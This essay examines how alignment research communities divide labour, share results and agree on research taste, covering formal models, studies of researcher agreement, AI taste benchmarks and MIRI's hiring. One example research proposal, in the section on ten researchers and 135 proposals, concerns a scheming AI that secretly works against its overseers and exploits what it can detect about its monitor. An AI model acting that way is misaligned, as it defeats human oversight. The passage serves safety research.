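With unlimited staff, approach A would have a 0.6 chance of success and approach B a 0.4 chance. If all ten researchers work on A, their chance is 0.6 × 10/11, or 0.55. If six work on A and four on B, the two approaches have chances of 0.51 and 0.32. Assuming that they succeed or fail independently and that one success is enough, the community's chance is 1 − (0.49 × 0.68), or 0.67. No other split gives a higher chance, but moving just one person from A to B raises the community's chance from 0.55 to 0.63.

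Now suppose that an approach needs at least eight people to have a good chance of success. With fewer, its chance is 0.05. With eight or more, A's chance is 0.6 and B's is 0.4.

| People on A and B | Chance if each extra person adds less | Chance if an approach needs eight people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

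In the second case, the community should keep eight people on A and let the other two work on whatever they like. If it divides evenly, it loses most of its chance of success. Delbrück's phage treaty is a real example of critical mass, since laboratories could compare results only once enough of them used the same viruses.

Kitcher found a similar contrast using smoother curves. If an approach reaches its full potential with fewer than half of the available people, the community should divide. If reaching that potential would take everyone, or more people than there are, they should all join the better approach.

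Someone still has to choose B, and Kitcher thought ambition might be enough to make them do it. Suppose researchers want a prize, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. In the first example, when all ten work on A, each has about a 5% chance of the prize, while someone who left for B would have a 20% chance. People keep leaving until six are on A and four on B, when nobody gains by switching (ignoring cases where both approaches succeed). In the second example, each person on A has a 6% chance and someone who left alone would have 5%, so nobody leaves.

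Kitcher noticed that large communities can get stuck like this, and suggested that the heads of laboratories could help by taking their students with them when they switch approaches. Suppose all twenty researchers are on A, and an approach still needs eight. If one laboratory head moves eight of them to B, the community's chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.76, and each of the eight now has a 5% chance of the prize instead of 3%. A research school whose members all follow their leader can therefore be good for a field, as long as other schools are working on something else.

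These results depend heavily on how the two approaches are related. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that they could not both succeed. This makes variety look better, giving the six-and-four split in the first example a 0.83 chance of success. But if B works only when A would have worked anyway, the same split has a 0.51 chance of success, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Projects within one group can easily be related in this way if they all depend on the same assumption about what an AI system is.

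Kitcher also assumed that researchers know each approach's chance of success and how many people are working on it, and admitted that this was an idealization. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticized both Kitcher's model and a later one by Michael Strevens. According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions changes how the models behave. Kitcher's argument still shows that a community can choose badly even when each member chooses well, but it's much less useful for deciding how many people a real field should put on its second-best idea.

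### Who should hear whose results?

Kitcher's prize-seekers spread out because they think about what the others are doing. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) found that a community can sometimes keep its variety even when each member simply works on whatever looks best to them, if the members hear less about one another's results.

In Zollman's example, four medical researchers compare a well-understood treatment with a new one that is actually better. At first, they put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they test it. Both get a mildly discouraging result, one that has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

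Each discouraging result reduces the odds that the new treatment is better to two thirds (0.4/0.6) of their previous value. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, and after hearing about both results gives the new treatment a 46% chance of being better and stops testing it. Everyone else stops too, and since work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, they never find out that they were wrong. If the optimist had seen only one of the results, their estimate would have been about 56%, and they would have run another test.

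The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works the same way. An old method succeeds half the time. Agents know that a new method succeeds with probability 0.5 + *ε* or 0.5 − *ε*, but not which. In each round, every agent uses the method they think is better *n* times, then updates on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. If someone tries the new method *n* times and has *s* successes, Bayes's rule tells everyone who sees this to update as follows:

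$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2s-n}$$

With *ε* = 0.001, a poor run of 480 successes in 1,000 tries multiplies the odds by about 0.85. This can lower someone's confidence in the new method from 52% to 48%, so they stop trying it.

Zollman set up the model so that the new method was better, then ran it 10,000 times on each of several networks. In a cycle, each agent sees only the results of its two neighbours, while in a complete network each agent sees everyone's results. The complete network settled on an answer much faster but was wrong more often. Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six agents and found that those with a smaller share of the possible links were more reliable. Four of the five most reliable six-agent networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

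A bad run of results does more damage in a dense network because everybody sees it at once. Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. When only one person was still trying the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody trying it in the next round.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with many other settings and found that sparse networks were more reliable only in a small part of the range. Zollman had set the new method's success rate at 0.501. For groups of ten making 1,000 tries a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points at a success rate of 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525. Random variation explains why. A method that succeeds 50.1% of the time will give a misleading result, with fewer than 500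 successes, in about 46% of batches of 1,000. At 52.5%, this happens in only about 5% of batches.

The cycle's advantage in accuracy also shrinks as groups grow, while the extra time it needs increases sharply. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle reached the right answer 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, and the complete network took 20.

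Limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and methods that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be strange to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They prefer having a few stubborn or curious people who keep testing the unpopular method, or a rule about how much evidence the community needs before giving up on it. Both keep the method in use while letting everyone see all the data. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, dense networks did better than sparse ones when agents often tried the method they thought was worse.

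Filtering recruits by taste could do more harm in this model than dense communication. Zollman gave agents random starting beliefs, so each was equally likely to favour either method. In a group of six, the chance that nobody began by trying the new method was 1 in 64. If the group recruited people who each had a 10% chance of favouring the new method, that chance would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. If nobody tried it, changing who talks to whom would make no difference, because there would be no results from the new method to share.

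### Ten judges who share their mistakes

Groups often rely on several people's opinions, hoping that their errors will cancel out. In the selection model, five judges from the same school were little better than one. A standard formula for averages explains why.

Suppose that each of *n* judges gives a proposal a score equal to its true quality plus an error. The errors have variance *σ*², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. To find the variance of the average score, we add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρσ*², and divide by *n*²:

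$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

A panel of *n* independent judges would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*. The real panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges with a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | What ten judges are worth | What any number of judges is worth at most |
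|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand judges are worth less than two independent ones. But if five of the ten judges came from another school and their errors were unrelated to those of the other five, the panel would be worth 2.9 independent judges. This assumes the new judges are as accurate as the old ones. A group that adds outsiders who know much less could easily make its decisions worse.

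Judges can make correlated errors even if they have different training and see different evidence. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) explains this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blue marbles and one red, and the first three people have all said "red".

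The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your evidence and theirs combined is either tied or favours red. You learn less from the second person's announcement, because they may have drawn the same marbles as you and followed the first, and almost nothing from the third's. You say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of the marbles drawn were blue. Experiments with real people have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way. A research group could partly avoid this by having everyone write down an opinion before the most senior person speaks.

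Something like this seems to happen in biomedicine. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes research on published claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several papers making the same claim, they were much more likely to cite the same literature, use the same methods and report results that agreed with their earlier work. Their claims were also harder to replicate. The scientists weren't randomly assigned to networks, so weak claims might attract fewer outsiders, but the pattern is what we would expect if close colleagues made correlated errors.

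Members of such a group can mistake repeated agreement for confirmation. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) borrows the term "illusory robustness" for cases where people wrongly assume that several lines of evidence are independent. As a field narrows, its members get better at predicting one another's results and can become too confident that their findings apply elsewhere.

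It is hard to measure *ρ* without knowing the right answers. Two judges may often agree because both are usually right, or because both learned the same mistake. Researchers who predict the results of experiments can eventually count how often they were wrong about the same ones. Researchers doing conceptual alignment work can usually measure only how much they agree.

### Copying and collaborating

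Real problems usually have more than two possible solutions. Some modellers imagine the possible solutions as a landscape, where each point is a solution and its height is how good that solution is. A searcher who only walks uphill may get stuck on a low hill. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated groups of such searchers, who could also copy a contact who was doing better. Groups whose networks spread information efficiently did well at first but ended up with worse solutions, because everyone soon gathered on the same hill.

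Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this with 180 people trained in statistics. In one task, participants predicted a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include in a model, so there were 2¹⁴ (16,384) possible models. In each of 15 rounds, they could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model. In half of the groups, participants could copy from anyone but saw only the top four scores. In the other half, they saw the scores of four neighbours.

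After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse groups had found the better solution in all eight paired trials. In four of those trials they found the best possible solution, which none of the fully connected groups did. People in both kinds of group tried new solutions equally often, but in the sparse groups they searched in different places.

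The experiment deliberately followed Lazer and Friedman's model closely. Participants could not discuss the problem, and the system reversed any change that worsened their score. In an earlier experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found that efficient networks performed "unambiguously better".

The difference may come from how people use their contacts. In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that sparse networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, but dense ones did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, let agents ask for help as well as copy. Agents in this model have different skills, and each skill lets them see some solutions that others would miss. An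 agent who collaborates keeps its current solution and learns what its contacts would try next if they started from it.

The sparse network did better when agents mostly copied, and the dense one did better when they mostly collaborated. On hard problems, agents in a fully connected group who only copied found worse solutions than agents who worked alone. Copying did raise the average agent's performance, since everyone eventually got the best solution anyone had found. Akçakır and colleagues recommend collaborating first and copying later.

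This is probably the most useful result for a small research group, whose members can hardly avoid talking to one another. A mentor who suggests what to check next in a student's project is collaborating, while a student who drops the project to join the mentor's is copying. But collaboration helps in this model only because agents' skills differ. Someone with exactly the same skill as you can't show you anything you haven't already seen. A group that has selected its members strongly for taste may therefore collaborate constantly and gain very little.

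### Which assumptions fit alignment research?

Alignment is a young field with few people and slow feedback, so some of these assumptions fit it much better than others.

| Assumption | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| There are few researchers and little new evidence in each round | Yes, especially in conceptual work |
| Researchers work on whatever they think is most promising | Mostly, though funders and employers limit their choices |
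| There is an established method whose success rate everyone knows | No |
| Researchers can recognize a correct answer when someone finds it | Sometimes in empirical work, but often not in conceptual work |
| Different approaches succeed or fail independently | Unknown |
| An approach needs some minimum number of people | Unknown, and probably different for theory and experiments |
| Judges' errors have a low correlation | Unknown |

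The case for variety depends on Kitcher's explicit assumption that everyone can recognize a correct answer. In the first example with ten researchers, suppose the community accepts A's answer unless it notices that A is wrong and B is right. If it never notices, the six-and-four split succeeds only 51% of the time, compared with 55% when everyone works on A. For the split to break even, the community has to notice about one time in five. That isn't a very high standard, but a group whose members all learned to find A's kind of answer convincing could fail to meet it.

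In most of these models, results are noisy but not systematically misleading, so an agent who keeps testing a method will eventually learn how good it is. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, dropped this assumption. Their simulated scientists explore a world with regular patterns surrounded by noise. Each scientist collects data, fits a small neural network to it, which serves as the scientist's theory, and sometimes copies parts of other scientists' theories. The simulated scientists can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, but Louis and Dubova can also check it against the true patterns.

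Across 2,301 simulations, the simulated scientists consistently thought their theories were better than they were. They overestimated them more when the world was more complex and when they preferred to copy theories that looked successful. They discarded bad theories efficiently, but explored fewer possibilities and missed better ones. When they adjusted whom they learned from to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories became less accurate.

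This is the closest of these models to conceptual alignment research, where people also have to judge ideas by how well they seem to explain what is already known. But the simulated scientists still had data that a bad theory could fail to fit. Louis and Dubova also left out mentors and prestige to isolate the effect of apparent success. A real group has both, which could make overconfidence worse, although real researchers can also look for counterexamples.

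In his 2025 review, Zollman concludes that in models and experiments, variety is consistently useful on hard problems and unimportant on easy ones, though many of the models' predictions remain untested. Alignment is surely a hard problem in this sense. But variety usually delays agreement, and a slower group's greater reliability won't help people who need an answer before the group has found one. These models can't predict how much time alignment researchers have. If they have little, the best compromise may be the one Rosenstock and colleagues prefer, in which everyone shares their results but a few stubborn or curious people keep working on what the others have given up on. In a real field, those people would probably need secure funding.

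## How much do alignment researchers agree about what good work is?

Ten judges who make the same mistakes are little better than one. Nobody knows how much alignment researchers' mistakes overlap, but it is easier to measure how often they agree. If strong filtering had given the field a common taste, two researchers who read the same proposals separately should usually prefer the same one. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this for *TASTE* and found that the researchers agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

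### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research, so they needed human judgements for comparison. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience from MATS and Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's AI models, wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks by a scheming AI (one that secretly works against its overseers) when nobody has designed a test for those attacks. A monitored model can detect things about its monitor, such as delays, so one proposal was to compare attacks by a model that has only the monitoring rules with attacks by one that also has records of its own earlier work under those rules.

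Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored the three proposals alone, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher), and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the same discussion.

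| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement among the ten researchers as a whole, though each pair may have settled on its own shared view.

Agreement did rise after discussion, by nine points, among the strongly confident judgements. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not raise agreement, so Baig and colleagues think that discussion added something new. The most obvious possibility is that one partner had spotted a mistake. But the two agreement figures rest on only 70 and 58 comparisons, and the rise is about one standard error even if all the comparisons were independent. They weren't, since one researcher supplied 30 of the 58. It seems fairly safe to conclude that confident researchers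 agreed more than chance after discussion, but the evidence that discussion caused the rise is much weaker.

Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers had no skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *a*, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

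Agreement of 53% corresponds to *a* = 0.62. Someone who is right 62% of the time is a useful adviser, and a majority vote of five such people would be right about 72% of the time. But with so few comparisons, the true agreement could easily be 50%, which would mean no skill, or 58%, which would mean an accuracy of 70%. The formula also fails if researchers share their mistakes.

### What did they disagree about?

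Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
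| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

In one case, two researchers disagreed about which plan was best. One favoured checking whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces in the model, as the simplest place to start. The other thought this plan lacked novelty and preferred a different one. After talking, they understood each other but kept their original rankings.

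This was a difference in taste, and so were most of the disagreements in the top two rows of the table, at least in Nanda's broad sense, which includes a researcher's theories about the subject. Those two rows together make up 44%. Misreadings, confusing texts, unclear questions and gaps in knowledge make up another 37%, so a committee can reject a good proposal because somebody skimmed it. A group could reduce these disagreements by giving its reviewers more time.

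The proposals were also quite similar in quality. The model had written 80 for each question, and Baig and colleagues had cut these to three through several rounds of automatic filtering. Of the researchers' scores, 72% were a 2 or a 3. People who disagree about which of two middling proposals is slightly better might still agree that both are better than a terrible one.

### How 53% became 77%

A test of AI models needs answers that people can agree on, so Baig and colleagues kept a judgement only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart.

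Four researchers judged the three possible pairs of proposals for each of 45 questions, which gave about 540 judgements. Only 19 met both conditions. Baig and colleagues therefore also compared proposals written for different questions, which was possible because everyone had used the same scale. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

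Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by drawing one score for each proposal at random from researchers in the opposing discussion pairs and checking which proposal had the better score. The result matched the original preference 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

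The 77% figure depends somewhat on which pairs they dropped. When they made some of the cuts at random, it ranged from 70% to 82%. It was about 70% without the four proposals that appear ten times each. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, and four supplied none.

Researchers agree 77% of the time when one of them sees a large difference and feels sure about it. A funder choosing between two decent proposals can expect agreement closer to 53%.

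### A shared agenda and divided judges

The proposals reflected much less disagreement than there was among the researchers. To generate the questions, Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals by people at just three organizations: Anthropic, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. All 93 were for empirical work on AI control, model organisms or scalable oversight.

Baig and colleagues built in some of this uniformity. They told the model to avoid most work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, which another team handled, and to propose only things useful to Anthropic. They also treated similarity to the 93 originals as a sign of quality. This was sensible for their purpose, but the study therefore cannot show what the ten researchers would have chosen from a wider range of options.

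It does show that people can work within one agenda and still disagree about almost every project in it. If a committee of these researchers chose which control projects to fund, the result would depend a lot on which of them were on it, and over several years it would probably fund quite a variety. But a proposal for a mathematical theory of agency might never reach the committee.

A group that filters by taste can therefore be strict about agendas and close to random in choosing projects. The worry about blind spots mostly concerns agendas. To test whether the field has schools, somebody would have to mix these proposals with others from theoretical groups such as MIRI and have members of every group score all of them. If the field does have schools, researchers should agree more with their own colleagues than with outsiders, and agree most about which areas deserve any work at all.

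The sample was only ten people, and none had more than four years' experience, which is less than the people who choose students and fund projects usually have. Some of them judged proposals outside their own area. They also read only model-written proposals of about 200 to 250 words, which may hide the details that experts use to tell a good plan from a plausible one. Baig and colleagues separately had people compare human-written and machine-written proposals, and each kind won about half the time. The judges also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result is mostly evidence that they were guessing, rather than that the machine's proposals were as good.

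### Agreement about arguments

Conceptual researchers may agree more easily on whether an argument is good than on whether a project is. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected short texts that defend a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, along with critiques of each text. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, correctness and how central a point it attacks.

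Three raters scored critiques of an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only describes what somebody believes. Another was that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs can be true only if people ought to do what she thinks they ought to. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

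To test agreement more carefully, four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They all then spent seven or eight hours discussing the results. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards, they were within about 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. The raters could agree on how strong a critique was even when they held opposite views about its conclusion.

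Agreement on the critiques was much better than agreement on proposals, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. Many of the critiques were plainly bad, which makes agreement easier. The raters were also close collaborators with a common rubric, so they may share a taste in arguments that philosophers elsewhere would dispute. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

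Still, the finding suggests that a group doing conceptual research can catch a bad step in an argument even if its members come from different schools of thought. But catching bad steps, like checking proofs, helps less with choosing problems.

### Teaching a model what researchers like

If AI models take over more of alignment research, they will need taste, and human approval is the obvious source. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on their 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the human preference 60% of the time, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and only Fable 5's was distinguishable from chance, narrowly.

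General ability seemed to matter little. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, while the far more capable Opus 5 scored 51%. Yet in the same month Opus 5 topped the index that Cooper and colleagues built from their rated arguments and two tests of consistency and decision theory. It scored 73.6, and they estimate that the best achievable score is about 91. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, explains that the score on the rated arguments is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated limit on that part is about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy and even a perfect judge would fall short of 100.

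Some of the models' trouble with proposals came from judging how well each one answered its question, which Baig and colleagues had told them not to do. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time if it was shown the question and 47% if it wasn't. The preferences of five leading models also closely followed their own ratings of importance, which hardly predicted what the researchers liked. The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better, but the models mostly ignored novelty when choosing.

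Baig and colleagues also gave the models examples of earlier human judgements, which helped some models and hurt others. The models often picked up crude rules about individuals, such as that a certain researcher dislikes synthetic data and rarely gives a 4. A new student who wants to please a mentor might do much the same. Learning these rules could raise a model's score without making it any better at predicting which projects will work.

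Other researchers have trained models on the approval of a whole field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can expect to receive:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\,[c_t(p)]$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>*(*p*) is the number of new citations that paper *p* gets in year *t*. The dataset of 2.1 million papers yielded about 720,000 pairs, each from the same field and period. A model was given the titles and abstracts in each pair and rewarded for picking the paper with more citations. The larger main model improved from 70% to 83% correct, slightly ahead of OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5.4. It also got 83% on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended.

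The model clearly learned something about what scientists will cite. In one example, the task was to choose between a new training algorithm and a method for producing training data, without having to assess whether either worked. The model correctly chose the algorithm. The reasoning it generated was that such algorithms stay useful for longer, while data methods change quickly.

Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. They defend their approach with David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But the ten safety researchers, who were qualified judges, did not reach a joint verdict at first. Citation counts do provide a joint verdict by adding up thousands of choices, though some of those choices follow fashion or the author's fame. If many researchers used the same model to choose their topics,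 they would also produce the next round of citations, so the model could look increasingly accurate while everyone worked on the same things.

A model with an odd bias against synthetic data could affect every group that uses the model, whereas a mentor with the same bias affects only a handful of students.

### Scoring taste by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's research by its results, not by whether people approve of the plan or find it elegant or fashionable. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model, and scores the results automatically. The model designs and interprets experiments but doesn't write the code. A separate AI agent runs every experiment, so that good programming can't hide bad judgement. The model gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

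For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours and then worked under the same conditions. At least two tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted. A model's taste is then

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{chip hours the model needed to reach the same score}}$$

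If a model reaches a score in 20 hours that takes an expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above the experts' level of 1. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only about every 15 months.

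| Source | What counts as good judgement | Best model's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Preferring the proposal that a confident researcher preferred | 60% | 77% |
| Tong and colleagues | Picking the paper with more citations | 83% | None |
| Cooper and colleagues (whole index) | Mostly, rating arguments as experts did | 73.6 | Estimated ceiling of 91 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Reaching a given score with less computing | 2.3 | 1 |

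The two studies differ too much for this table to show that models have better taste than people in AI research but worse taste in AI safety. Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem, so they tested how well people and models chose experiments, but not how well they picked problems, which is all that Olah first meant by taste. They also deliberately chose problems with a fast, reliable score that their experts could learn from. The two studies tested different models as well, and Baig and colleagues' results do not include Opus 5.5.

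A major advantage of scoring by results is that it can correct mistakes a whole field shares. Suppose every expert wrongly believes that a certain training method generalizes well. A model that learns from their approval will recommend the method and get full marks, and the mistake may never be discovered. If the model has to reach a score instead, it will try the method, do badly and move on after an afternoon.

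Reviewers' opinions of research ideas can also change a good deal once they see results. In earlier work on language research, reviewers had rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In a 2025 experiment, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. After reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores for the model's ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

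In alignment, the most important results are often ones nobody can get yet. Jaffe and Sherburn could include a problem on making a model resist hostile prompts because researchers can count how many prompts succeed. But they can't yet measure how often a method for supervising far more capable systems will fail, because those systems don't exist. Other labels have the same limits as approval. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used conference reviewers' scores to label 1,099 machine-learning proposals as more or less sound, so the accuracy of its labels depends on the reviewers' judgment.

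### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

Baig and colleagues had a small version of this problem when they selected the model's proposals for similarity to the human ones. The proposals got better, in the researchers' opinion, but also less novel. To keep the set varied, the researchers had to give the model different papers each time and have a person check the final selection for diversity.

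By default, models repeat themselves a lot. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. A scientist who asks for one idea might not notice the repetition, because that idea can look original, but it becomes visible when thousands of scientists ask.

The largest study of what scientists work on is by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, who published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They used a language model to find which of 41.3 million natural-science papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.6% smaller, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards established problems with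 plenty of data.

The 4.6% fall is modest, and some of it may be a selection effect, because scientists who already worked on data-rich problems had the most reason to adopt AI. Much of the AI in these papers was specialized software for analysing data, so the result may not apply to researchers who ask a chatbot what to work on.

Some evidence points the other way. Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that scientists who began writing with language models cited a more diverse set of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less-cited papers. A good search tool can plausibly do this by finding a relevant paper that nobody in the scientist's circle has read.

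The two findings are compatible, since people can read more widely while working on a narrower set of problems. Wider reading would benefit a small alignment group because it could bring in objections from outside the group's school of thought. But if Hao and colleagues are right that AI draws research toward areas with plenty of data, AI tools will first make projects with a measurable score easier and faster, and a group could drift away from conceptual questions without deciding that they were unimportant.

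## What did strong filtering do for MIRI's theoretical research?

From 2013 MIRI's researchers worked mainly on mathematical theory, and for years its leaders hired only people who closely shared their taste in problems. The researchers were therefore unlikely to drift towards a project because it had a measurable score. The leaders also wrote frankly about whom they wanted, what they kept private and what failed, so outsiders can study this taste filter more closely than most others.

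### A taste for becoming less confused

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called the aim of this research "deconfusion", roughly learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, while a student today can avoid that confusion by learning Georg Cantor's concepts. Soares thought that people were still similarly confused about words like "optimization", and that nobody could safely aim a powerful AI system without better concepts.

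Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues worked out in 2016, is an example of this taste. In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it must assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is a 7, although any sensible person would say about one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical claims, where a share pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price works as a probability. A logical inductor sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can do this, and that its prices reflect many patterns long before anyone has a proof. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but Soares considered it an achievement because nobody could write down any such theory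 a few years earlier.

Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency studies agents that are part of the world they act on, which the usual picture of an agent leaves out. A chess program sits outside the board, and no move can damage it. But a robot that plans repairs to a building may have its own computer in the basement, so its plans can affect its own hardware. The robot is also smaller than the world it has to model, and its parts may pursue conflicting goals. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists one group of these problems as "embedded world-models", which concern how to model a large physical environment that has no sharp boundary with the agent. Demski and Garrabrant mostly showed where existing theories fail. By MIRI's standards that was real progress, since Soares considered stating a problem precisely to be half the work of solving it.

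Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted results that looked difficult. In an email published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), he wrote that a hard proof usually meant MIRI was still flailing around. He expected that ideas that would one day work in a safe AI would probably have a simple core, and that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may well be right, but a group that works this way has very little it can show a sceptic.

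### Who got in

According to Soares, MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste from the people it hired, and only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up its work. In 2017 it started projects that involved writing software to test ideas, so it could also use good engineers, and it relaxed the requirement to a "fairly close" fit. Soares added that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

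Soares relaxed the filter because the new projects gave researchers more clues about where to go next, which also helps explain why it had been so strict. When research offers few clues, newcomers need to arrive with good judgement, and the person hiring them can compare it only with their own. A group therefore has the most reason to filter by taste when it has little way to check whether its own taste is good.

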